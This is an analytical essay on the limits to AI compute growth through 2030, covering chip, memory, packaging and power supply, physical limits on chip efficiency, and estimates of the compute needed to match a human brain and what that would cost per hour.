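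By the same figures, high-bandwidth memory already takes up roughly a quarter of all memory wafers, about the same as AI's share of leading-edge logic. Suppliers could convert some more lines to it, but AI servers also need a lot of ordinary memory. Ordinary memory has also become so expensive that suppliers earn about as much from it as from high-bandwidth memory, so AI companies will probably have to pay more to get them to convert lines. Ranade thinks the shortfall is larger for memory than for computing chips. If so, the 32 and 43 months in the table are too generous, at least until new memory fabs open.

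### Packaging

Packaging was the tightest limit in late 2024 and early 2025, but it eased quickly. TSMC's CoWoS process, which joins logic and memory, handled roughly 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 a year later, and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. That is almost a fivefold increase in two years. Borecraft reports planned growth of 80% a year through 2027.

Customers still want more capacity, and Futurum Group's *Can Intel Foundry’s Advanced Packaging Bring the Terafab Vision to the Stars?* reports that they have booked all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity through at least 2028. But capacity can grow fast even when it is fully booked, and TSMC has little reason to build more packaging lines than it has wafers to fill. Specialist firms such as Amkor can take on some of the work, and Intel sells a rival process that Google and Amazon have begun to use. Packaging tools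 are simpler than the tools that print transistors, so this limit should be the easiest of the three to relieve again.

### Electricity

Chips also need power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year, nearly as fast as compute.

Power doesn't have to grow quite as fast as compute, because newer chips do more calculation per watt. The power capacity of OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the company's compute grew about fourfold a year while its power capacity tripled, so compute per watt rose by about a third a year. At that rate, the world's AI data centres would need about 1.9 times as much power each year to support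 2.5-fold growth in compute.

OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips for its 1.9 gigawatts of power. At that ratio, the 16 million or so that Epoch AI estimates were operating worldwide at the end of 2025 would use about 18 gigawatts. Four more years of 1.9-fold annual growth would bring that to about 230 gigawatts, which is nearly half of the average electricity consumption of the United States, or about 7% of the world's.

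Developers can build a large solar farm with batteries in a year or two. A gas plant usually takes several years, and longer when turbine makers have a backlog, while a nuclear reactor often takes ten years. Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by putting gas turbines next to the data centre, as xAI did in Memphis. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI chips, so AI companies can pay much more for it than most other customers. Finding 230 gigawatts by the end of 2029 would still be extremely hard. Electricity could easily become the tightest limit around then, even if it isn't now.

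### Can the growth last until 2030?

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues judge that the compute used to train a leading model could keep growing at its current rate, which they put at about fivefold a year, until around 2030 without running into fundamental limits in chipmaking or energy. Their figures for 2030 are not very consistent, though. They mention that fivefold growth for five years gives roughly 3,000 times as much compute, but in their summary they say that the largest models could use 125 times as much by 2030 without hitting hard limits. A 125-fold increase is only 2.6-fold a year over five years, or 3.3-fold a year over four.

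The best-known analysis behind such forecasts is *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which Epoch AI published in 2024. It examined four possible limits: electricity, chip production, data, and delays within the hardware. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google DeepMind, relies on it for the view that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is plausible by 2030. That would be 10,000 times as much computation as OpenAI used for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites the same analysis for a further 10,000-fold increase from early 2025, with electricity as the first limit. That seems too high if it refers to the same run, because part of the increase since GPT-4 had already happened. By the end of 2025 the largest runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, which leaves a factor of at most 2,000. If training runs grew fivefold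 a year, they would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a little under five years.

The supply of chips could support a run of that size. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A developer that trains for 100 days at 40% of that speed needs about 58 million H100-equivalents, or twice as many at the 20% that Dan Fu described. The world had bought about 20 million by the end of 2025, and 2.6-fold growth would bring that to 52 million by the end of 2026. At 40%, the run would need slightly more than all the AI chips in the world today. If AI's share of wafers stopped rising immediately, new compute would still grow by 1.25 × 1.5, or about 1.9-fold a year, and the world would have about 450 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. The run would take up 13% of them, or 26% at the lower speed.

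This explains how Bengio and colleagues and Ranade can both be right. Ranade was describing the total number of wafers, while Bengio and colleagues were describing a single training run, which can grow faster than the total by using a larger share of it. A company's compute can also grow faster than the world's by becoming a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world triples its own, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, neither could grow much faster than the world's supply.

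Money could run out sooner. The DeepMind study noted that the 2024 analysis did not show that developers would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. Developers have since spent that much, and Epoch AI expected worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026. But it calculated that fourfold growth in total compute would require investment to more than double every year, which it thinks is only feasible if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of scaling up chips and power enough for transformative AGI by 2043 at 46%, but they were considering a far larger expansion than one training run would need.

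### Terafab and other new capacity

The most ambitious plan for new capacity is Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk wants to build and run. Digital Citizen's *Intel CEO Says AI Growth Is Straining Chip Supply* reports that Terafab will probably use Intel's 14A process. Shilov's *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Musk denied rumours that TSMC would take over the project, and Intel confirmed that its own deal still stood.

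Terafab probably can't add much to the supply of wafers before 2030. Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona* reports that Intel itself plans to start high-volume production with High-NA machines only in 2028. A new factory needs a building, tools and a long period of improving its yield, and the waiting times Ranade gave suggest that even the building and tools would be ready only near the end of the decade. Patel pointed out to Ranade that Terafab would not increase the world's supply of silicon while tools are the bottleneck, because every machine it buys is unavailable to another fab. Ranade agreed that suppliers could provide more power, water and materials, but not more tools.

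Terafab could still help. A huge, reliable order would give ASML and the other toolmakers a reason to expand, which would raise output in the 2030s. Musk also plans to package chips on the same site, and the packaging operation might become useful before the fab does, since TSMC raised its own packaging capacity almost fivefold in two years.

Existing companies are more likely than new ones to increase wafer production before 2030, because they already have trained staff and working processes. Intel, for example, can reuse about 80% of the tools from its 18A process for its 14A process. In October 2026, Intel was installing production tools at a new fab in Arizona.

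### What happens when supply falls behind

If AI's share of wafers stops rising and no new source of growth replaces it, new compute would grow about 1.9-fold a year instead of threefold, as long as chips keep improving. A twelvefold increase would then take about four years instead of a little over two, and a thousandfold increase about eleven years instead of a little over six. If superintelligence needs an increase in that range, the supply limit would delay it by roughly two to five years, unless AI itself speeds up chipmaking. The delay would last many decades only if superintelligence needed far more compute than that or growth stopped almost completely.

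Even if chip production stopped growing, the amount of compute would still rise, because chips last for years and new ones add to the old. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) considers a case in which companies neither improve their chips nor increase the number they make each year, and finds that the installed total could still rise to about seven times a year's production. On the figures above, the world will have added about 32 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and will have 52 million at the end of the year. If it added another 32 million every year, the total would grow by 62% in 2027, 38% in 2028 and 28% in 2029, and would eventually level off at more than 200 million.

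The installed chips can also do more than their raw computing power suggests. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when compute grew 2.6-fold. Developers can also keep training new models on the chips they have, using better algorithms each time. For these reasons, Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stall in 2029, even if the leading developers run out of spare compute to rent by then.

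## Physical limits on what a chip can do

Even if the industry could make as many chips as it liked, progress might slow once each new chip was hardly better than the last. Dettmers's December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* makes the best-known case that chips have already reached this point. He knows the subject well, having developed widely used methods for running AI models in less memory.

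### Dettmers's argument

Dettmers starts from the point that computation is physical. To calculate anything useful, a chip has to move data to the circuits that do the arithmetic and combine it there. Smaller transistors make the arithmetic much more efficient but help less with moving the data. His example is the *cache*, a small memory close to the processor's arithmetic circuits. A processor has several caches built with the same technology, and the larger ones are slower simply because the data has farther to travel. He writes that designers could easily fit enough arithmetic circuits for 10¹⁹ FLOP per second on one chip, but that no memory could supply them with data fast enough.

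He then argues that steady progress in any field needs exponentially growing resources, because new ideas mostly refine old ones and each refinement adds less. AI follows this pattern in one respect: each equal drop in a model's prediction error takes several times as much compute as the last. Equal drops in error need not be equally useful, so this alone doesn't show that the benefits shrink. For years AI developers could meet this growing need for compute because chips improved exponentially too.

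According to Dettmers, that ended around 2018, when GPUs, the type of chip that runs most AI, reached their best performance per dollar. He attributes later gains to features that designers can add only once: 16-bit arithmetic, specialised circuits for multiplying matrices (Nvidia's Tensor Cores), high-bandwidth memory, a unit that copies data while the chip calculates, 8-bit arithmetic and finally 4-bit arithmetic. He thinks designers have no features of similar value left to add.

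Engineers can still improve how whole racks of chips work together, but Dettmers expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027. After that, each further step in AI would take exponentially more resources, so he gives scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years". A superintelligence would face the same end to hardware gains, and he thinks it could fill gaps in what AI can do but not improve itself without limit.

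### Why smaller transistors stopped saving enough power

Until the mid-2000s, chipmakers could make chips faster without making them hotter. A transistor that switches f times a second uses power of roughly

power = C × V² × f

where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, or how much charge the transistor takes up per volt. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its old size. The capacitance also falls to 0.7. Under a rule that the engineer Robert Dennard described in 1974, they could lower the voltage to 0.7 as well and raise the frequency 1.43-fold. Each transistor then used 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43 = 0.49 times as much power and took up 0.49 times the area. A square millimetre of chip gave off the same heat as before while switching almost three times as often.

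The voltage stopped falling at around one volt because transistors leak a little current even when they are off, and the leakage grows roughly tenfold for every 60–100 millivolts cut from the voltage at which they switch on. With the voltage fixed, the same shrink and rise in frequency double the heat per square millimetre, so chipmakers largely stopped raising the frequency and used the extra transistors to do more calculations in parallel.

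This suits AI, which consists mostly of multiplications that a chip can do in parallel, but it takes more power. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers data on 102 chips. Nvidia's fastest model used 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025. However, the fastest chips did about 55% more 16-bit arithmetic per watt each year, so the end of Dennard's rule made progress harder but didn't stop it.

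### Waiting for memory

A large language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, the chip must read the model's *parameters*, the numbers set by training, from memory. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the chip does only one FLOP per byte it reads. According to *PAT* (2025), a paper on reducing wasted memory reads, Nvidia's Blackwell B200 chip needs 312 FLOP per byte to stay busy.

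The B200 reads about 8 terabytes a second, so it takes 17.5 milliseconds to read a model whose 70 billion parameters fill 140 gigabytes. With a single user, the chip has to read the whole model for each token, but the arithmetic for that token takes only 0.056 milliseconds, so the arithmetic circuits are idle 99.7% of the time.

Operators get around this by serving many users at once. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it for everyone's next token, so about 300 users would keep the arithmetic circuits busy. But the chip also stores a working record of each conversation, the *key-value cache*, and usually has to read it separately for each user. As *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, these records can take up as much memory as the model itself. Reading from separate memory chips also takes about 100 times as much energy as reading from memory on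 the same chip. Serving more users at once also makes each user wait longer for each token, as SemiAnalysis' *Ultra High Interactivity on NVIDIA* describes. Models that reason at length before answering make these problems worse because they write many more tokens.

Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that among Nvidia's fastest chips, 16-bit speed grew 69% a year, while memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read per second, grew only 30%. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Google engineers Ma and Patterson (2026) expect the gap to keep growing. They report that high-bandwidth memory became 35% more expensive per unit of bandwidth from 2023 to 2025, while ordinary memory fell to less than half its earlier price from 2022 to 2025. But the gap doesn't grow with every generation. To run at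 full speed, Nvidia's V100 chip of 2017 had to do 139 FLOP for each byte it read from memory. That requirement had roughly doubled by the B200, a Blackwell chip, but SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* found it about the same for Blackwell as for the generation before.

Dettmers is right that moving data is the bottleneck, but he exaggerates when he writes that the resources needed rise with the square of the distance. A signal's delay on a plain wire does rise that way, but designers put amplifiers along long wires, which makes the delay roughly proportional to the length. The energy needed is also proportional to the length.

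### Fewer bits per number

Halving the bits in each number usually doubles the speed of a chip's arithmetic, Del Sozzo and colleagues note. It also halves the data the chip has to read. Going from 16 bits to 4 should therefore make a chip four times as fast. Designers can gain even more by giving the low-precision circuits extra space. Nvidia's B300 does 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, about three times its 8-bit speed.

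Gains from using fewer bits per number have almost run out. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, a 4-bit number 16, and a 2-bit number 4. Developers can make 4 bits work by giving each small block of numbers its own scaling factor. Only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then 1, for at most a fourfold gain, and models would probably lose too much accuracy before then. Dettmers worked out which number formats and block sizes work best, and he says Nvidia built his findings into Blackwell. He expects further changes to bring only trade-offs between speed and memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues also think it implausible that chips can keep getting faster this way.

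### Did performance per dollar peak in 2018?

The dates of Dettmers's six one-off features don't fit his 2018 peak very well. Nvidia added three of them before then, 16-bit arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory in 2016 and Tensor Cores in 2017.

The V100 already had all three, so it is a good starting point for testing the claim. It did 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the B200, announced in 2024, does about 2,500 trillion. The V100 cost about $10,000, and Nvidia's chief executive said a Blackwell chip would cost $30,000–40,000. In seven years, then, speed rose 20-fold without any help from lower precision, and speed per dollar rose five- to sevenfold, or 26–31% a year. That is somewhat slower than before. Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures imply that speed per dollar grew about 37% a year over the whole period from 2007 to 2025, as speed rose 69% a year and prices 23%.

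Some of the gain since 2017 came from using more silicon and more power. The B200 has two large dies where the V100 had one, and it uses more than three times as much power. But these increases cannot account for all of the 20-fold gain, and the price comparison already includes the cost of the extra silicon.

Dettmers is much closer to the truth about memory. Bandwidth per dollar among Nvidia's fastest chips rose only 5.6% a year, and at that rate it takes almost 13 years to double.

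### Fu's reply

A week after Dettmers's essay, Together AI summarised a reply by Dan Fu, *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu puts utilisation in training at about 20%, based on runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, and says inference often uses less than 10% of the available arithmetic capacity. He also says developers have yet to fully exploit the gains from training in 4-bit arithmetic.

Fu is a vice-president at Together AI, which sells AI computing and so benefits if customers believe that better software will get much more out of its chips. His training figure is still plausible. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports that in tests on 128 H100 chips, newer software alone raised utilisation at 8-bit precision from 29.5% to 39.5%.

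Still, higher utilisation offers only a one-time gain. Raising it from 20% to 40% doubles the useful compute, and even reaching 100%, which is impossible, would only multiply it by five. The world's AI compute grows fivefold in less than two years.

His inference figure is weaker evidence of room for improvement, since the arithmetic circuits are idle mostly because the chip is waiting for data from memory, as Dettmers himself argues. Better software can serve more users at once and avoid some unnecessary memory reads, but it can't make the memory faster. So a chip that uses 5% of its arithmetic capacity can't necessarily be made twenty times faster.

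Fu also argues that existing models show little about the latest chips, because developers trained those models on older chips. He seems to be right. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported that Nvidia's new Blackwell racks were still too unreliable for very large training runs, even at the leading laboratories.

### Landauer's limit

The most basic limit on computing concerns energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always gives off heat.

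Imagine a box with a single gas molecule in it. A molecule in the left half stands for 0, and a molecule in the right half stands for 1. To erase the bit, someone has to get the molecule into the left half without knowing where it started. A piston can do this by moving in from the right until the gas has only half the space. A one-molecule gas in a volume V at temperature T has an average pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Adding up pressure times change in volume as the space shrinks from V to V/2 gives the necessary work:

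work = kT × (ln V − ln(V/2)) = kT ln 2

If the temperature stays the same, so does the molecule's energy, and all of the work leaves the box as heat. By the second law of thermodynamics, no other method can use less work on average. At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, the limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. One joule can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which Forethought calls a rough research note, assumes that each FLOP at 8-bit precision erases ten bits. Each operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, which erases eight bits, and the steps in between erase a few more. At Landauer's limit, a FLOP would therefore take about 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The B300 uses 1,100 watts for 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 2.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules each, more than eight million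 times as much. Forethought uses a rounder and slightly higher figure for today's efficiency and gets a factor of about three million.

Ordinary chips cannot get close to Landauer's limit. Each bit needs enough energy to stand out from random thermal motion, and the chance of an error is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that protects the bit. If a Blackwell chip's 208 billion transistors each switched two billion times a second, it would have about 4 × 10²⁰ chances for an error every second. Limiting errors to one a day would require E to be about 59 kT, or 85 times Landauer's limit.

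The wires are a bigger problem. Changing the voltage on a typical wire inside a chip by 0.7 volts takes around 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules for each micrometre of length, about 17,000 times Landauer's limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) notes that the wiring can be the main source of energy loss in modern chips. (CMOS is the standard type of transistor circuit.)

### How much room is left

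Forethought expects an efficiency gain of about 200-fold, or two orders of magnitude, from present technology. It expects a total gain of about six orders of magnitude if engineers can approach Landauer's limit. If efficiency kept growing at 55% a year, chipmakers would need twelve years to achieve the 200-fold gain.

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates how fast a single chip can get. In its data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, transistor size and the number of processing cores explain almost all of the improvement in speed. Epoch AI assumed that transistors would stop shrinking somewhere between roughly 0.7 and 3 nanometres, and that a core could not work with far fewer transistors than it has now. On these assumptions, GPU speed would plateau between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 32-bit arithmetic. Blackwell chips already reach nearly 10¹⁴.

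| Estimate | What it measures | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, present transistors | 32-bit speed of one chip, without Tensor Cores | about 1- to 13-fold |
| Forethought, present technology | calculations per joule | about 200-fold |
| Forethought, near Landauer's limit | calculations per joule | about 3-million-fold |

Epoch AI's estimate is the lowest partly because its model leaves out Tensor Cores. In a B200, these circuits already do 16-bit arithmetic about 30 times as fast as the other circuits do 32-bit arithmetic. The model also leaves out chips with several layers of circuits. Epoch AI cites another analysis in which transistors could become 20 to 100 times as dense, depending on whether such stacking works. The plateau is therefore a reasonable forecast of the gains from shrinking transistors, but not of all the gains possible from chip design.

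### Alternatives to present designs

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that erase information. A *reversible* computer keeps enough information to run every step backwards, so it could in principle use less energy than the limit allows for ordinary chips. Nobody has built one that competes with an ordinary processor. Cooling a chip to a very low temperature doesn't get around the limit, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the chip saves. Neither Epoch AI's plateau nor the 200-fold estimate covers quantum computers or neuromorphic chips, which imitate how nerve cells signal.

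Better memory will probably help sooner than any of these. Ma and Patterson describe a design that stacks flash memory, the kind in phones and memory cards, in the same way as high-bandwidth memory. It would hold about ten times as much data at similar bandwidth. Flash is slow to start reading and wears out with frequent writing, but it would suit a model's parameters, which don't change during inference. Another option is to put arithmetic circuits directly under the memory, which could cut power use by a factor of two to three. These stacks are hard to cool, but the circuits could run slowly because inference needs little arithmetic per byte. Both designs are still research proposals, but neither needs a new kind of transistor.

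### Dettmers's predictions a year later

In December 2025, Dettmers predicted that scaling had one or two years left, so some of his forecasts are still open. The AI models of 2026 are evidence against him. He had suggested that Google's latest Gemini model might mark a plateau, with no meaningful improvements to follow. Less than a year later, Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis. However, better training methods may explain much of that progress, which makes it weaker evidence about hardware.

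The evidence from the chips is mixed. Nvidia announced in 2025 that a rack of its next chips, called Rubin, would do 3.3 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as a Blackwell rack. According to Ma and Patterson, each memory stack in Rubin's generation can transfer up to 2,048 gigabytes a second, 63% more than the stacks in Blackwell. Dettmers had allowed for faster memory and better packaging, but not for such a large gain in arithmetic. In the summer of 2026, SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, which report independent tests, did not yet include the Rubin results that Nvidia had promised.

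Rubin may not improve performance per dollar much. *GTC 2026 recap* (2026) infers from Nvidia's usual pricing that the chips might cost almost five times as much per watt as Blackwell. Such a small gain would fit Dettmers's claim about cost, but it would result from Nvidia's pricing, which competition could bring down, rather than from a physical limit.

Dettmers has predicted an early end to progress before. In *Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near*, a reader quotes him as writing several years ago that chips would reach hard physical boundaries "within a couple of years". He still thought then that two more orders of magnitude of capability were realistic. It is too early to judge his forecast for rack-level improvements, which runs until 2027.

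### Would a limit on chips be a limit on AI?

Even if chips never improved beyond today's best, developers could use more of them. This is easy for inference, because separate groups of chips can serve separate users. Training a single model is harder, because all the chips have to work on it together. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes 2n³ FLOP and moves at least 6n² bytes at 16-bit precision, so the chip does at most n/3 FLOP per byte. A B200 therefore needs matrices with at least about 940 rows to reach its peak speed.

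When developers spread a model over more chips, each chip gets smaller matrices to multiply, and eventually it spends most of its time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* examines this problem for training runs beyond 10²⁸ FLOP. Some forecasters think a run twenty times that size, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, is possible by 2030. Developers could not simply keep adding chips to reach that size, but they could train for longer or process more text between updates.

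Better algorithms would also get more out of the same chips. Dettmers expects little from them, because he thinks the *transformer*, the design behind most large language models, is close to physically optimal. But his argument is about how efficiently a transformer moves and combines data, not how much it can learn from each example. Other designs also use the hardware differently. In their debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (January 2026), Dettmers and Fu discussed state-space models, which some systems already use. These models keep a fixed-size record instead of a key-value cache that grows with the conversation. Ma and Patterson point out that diffusion models, which draft all the tokens at once and then refine them, need more arithmetic but not more bandwidth. Designs like these could shift work from memory to arithmetic, which improves much faster.

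If chips stopped improving, electricity would probably become the tightest limit, because doubling the compute would double the power needed. On the estimate above, AI data centres used about 18 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or roughly half a percent of the world's electricity. Forethought suggests that AI's share could perhaps rise to 10–30%. With chips like today's, that would support 18 to 55 times as much compute, which the world would reach in three to four years at its recent growth rate. If chips became 200 times as efficient, it would support 3,600 to 11,000 times as much.

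## How much computing power human-level AI would need

Whether the world will have enough chips depends on how much computation it takes to match a person, and estimates of 10¹⁵ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second both have serious defenders. By the end of 2026 the world will have the equivalent of about 52 million Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Under the lower estimate, these chips could run 52 million artificial workers at once. Because those workers wouldn't sleep, they would work as many hours as about 220 million full-time employees. Under the higher estimate, the same chips could run only 520 workers.

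The figure also affects how much computation training would need. By the age of 32, a person has lived for about a billion seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, all the thinking in those years comes to 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of what the largest training runs had probably used by the end of 2025. At 10²⁰ FLOP per second, it comes to 10²⁹ FLOP, about half the size of the largest run that some forecasters think is possible by 2030. AI also usually needs far more practice than a person. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from about five million games against itself, more than anyone could play in dozens of lifetimes.

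### Counting events in the brain

Most estimates start from the brain, because it is the one machine that certainly does everything a person can do. The philosopher Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of making the estimate. The most common one counts signals. The brain's 100 billion or so neurons send each other brief electrical pulses, called spikes, across junctions called synapses. The formula is

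compute = number of synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. Some earlier authors assumed that neurons fire about 100 times a second, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for that. According to one study, an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith therefore assumes 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events a second.

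The computation needed to model each event is much harder to estimate. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which takes one addition. A more detailed model also tracks how the effect builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds, which one researcher estimated takes 40 FLOP. Carlsmith uses a range of 1 to 100 FLOP per event, so his range for the brain is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

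A simulation also has to calculate when each neuron fires. Simple models of a neuron need 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP per second, or around 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a more realistic model that neuroscientists have used for decades, need about 1.2 million FLOP per second for each neuron, or roughly 10¹⁷ for the whole brain. Including these calculations therefore doesn't change the range much.

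Carlsmith concludes that, given the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain. He thinks there is less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹. He stresses that these are estimates of what would be enough, and that a better program might need much less. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge to plan a new one, which shows how many are enough, though a better design might use fewer.

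### A million operations per synapse

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second. Sanders agreed in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of their essay that this amounts to about a million FLOP per second for each synapse. At Carlsmith's firing rates, each synaptic event would then take one to ten million FLOP, instead of the 1 to 100 that Carlsmith assumes. The two estimates differ because they make different assumptions about how much useful calculation happens inside a single cell.

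The best evidence for the higher figure comes from a 2020 study by Beniaguev and colleagues. They started with a detailed computer model of one large neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output to the millisecond. They needed a network with seven layers, which by Carlsmith's calculation uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second, or 2 × 10²¹ for a brain of 100 billion neurons. When the researchers removed the effects of one type of receptor from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, so the extra complexity seems to come from that receptor.

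Carlsmith gives several reasons not to rely on this result. The researchers themselves thought a smaller network could probably do the job. They also predicted the cell's voltage and the timing of every spike very precisely, and the brain may not need such precision. And a system can be hard to predict without doing much useful calculation, as with a hurricane, which forecasters need a supercomputer to predict.

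Multiplying by every neuron in the brain also exaggerates the total. The cortex has only about 16 billion neurons, and most neurons outside it are small cells with far fewer synapses. Counting only the cortex gives about 3 × 10²⁰, which is still within Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range.

Carlsmith also describes a reason to expect that processing inside a neuron adds little to the computing power needed. A neuron receives its inputs along a branching tree of fibres, and the branches can do some processing. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies a more complicated operation worth 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each apply such an operation to their own 100 inputs before the cell combines the results, the total is 1,120 FLOP, only 11% more. However, this comparison assumes that the simulation updates every input at every time step. Carlsmith's own range counts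 computation only when a spike arrives, and he admits that recalculating hundreds of branches every millisecond could raise that range by a factor of 100 or more.

Carlsmith's sources may also lean towards low figures. His project grew out of arguments by Dario Amodei, who then advised Carlsmith's employer and now heads Anthropic, and Carlsmith says the experts he reached may have been unusually sympathetic to low estimates. Neuroscientists also know too little about the brain to settle the question. Two researchers applied standard neuroscience methods to an old microprocessor that engineers fully understand, and they found interesting patterns but couldn't explain how it processes information.

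### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback and had advised Carlsmith, made the most detailed criticism of the higher estimate. If neurons are that powerful, he argued, copying the part of the brain that handles vision should take millions of times more compute than anyone had ever used, yet AI already matched people on many tests of vision. He saw little reason to think that cells do so much calculation internally while exchanging so little information. The many proteins in a synapse could be there for other reasons, such as keeping it alive and stable.

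Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer were not assuming an AI has to copy neurons. He said AI was already far better than people at some tasks, and they expected the first AGIs to be expensive and uneven and then improve. He also said he could easily be persuaded to lower the estimate a bit because, although it might take many artificial neurons to imitate one synapse, it probably also takes many synapses to imitate one artificial neuron.

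This last point weakens the whole method. Someone who needs a minute to multiply two long numbers by hand does about one FLOP a minute. By that measure, imitating an H100 would take 60,000 trillion people, but an H100 is clearly not that much more intelligent than a person. We can infer very little about how well two kinds of machine would do some other task from the resources one needs to imitate the other step by step.

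Christiano then used driving as a test. He assumed that people use more than 1% of the brain when they drive, which would be at least 10¹⁸ FLOP per second on the higher estimate. Self-driving cars used about 10¹⁴. Sanders called this an excellent argument but was reluctant to change his mind. The essay allowed for a very wide range around its figure for the brain, and a similar range for driving would run from 10¹⁴ to 10²³. The cars of 2023 also needed much more practice than a human learner and coped badly with unmapped roads or a firefighter waving them past a burning car. Sanders is right that these cars could not yet do everything a human driver does. But a range of nine orders of magnitude is hard to contradict, and the figure for self-driving cars was at the very bottom of it.

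Another objection relied on Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Christiano assumed that each FLOP erases at least 16 bits, so 10²⁰ FLOP per second would need at least 5 watts and 10²¹ would need about 50, while the brain runs on about 20. Sanders doubted that the brain works near the limit, and replied that a multiplication doesn't have to erase 16 bits, because the machine can keep one of the inputs.

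The reply saves the estimate only by making it less relevant to AI. If 10²⁰ is the amount of useful calculation in the brain, then the brain is implausibly close to the physical limit on energy efficiency. One study that Carlsmith cites found that nerve cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the theoretical minimum energy for each bit they handle. At that efficiency, 20 watts would support about 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁶ bits a second, close to Carlsmith's range. If 10²⁰ is instead the amount of computation needed to imitate the brain on a digital computer, the energy limit is not a problem, but an AI that works differently may need far less.

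### What an hour of human-level work would cost

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used a rental price of $2.50 an hour for a chip that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that price, the 100,000 chips needed to match their lower figure for the brain cost $250,000 an hour, ten thousand times their limit of $25. In mid-October 2026, customers paid an average of about $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The following costs use the $2.74 price.

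| Compute to match a person | FLOP per second | H100 chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10¹³ | 0.01 | $0.03 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 1 | $2.74 |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10¹⁷ | 100 | $274 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, low end | 10²⁰ | 100,000 | $274,000 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, high end | 10²¹ | 1,000,000 | $2.74 million |

At this price, $25 an hour pays for about nine chips, so an AI meets the threshold if it needs less than about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

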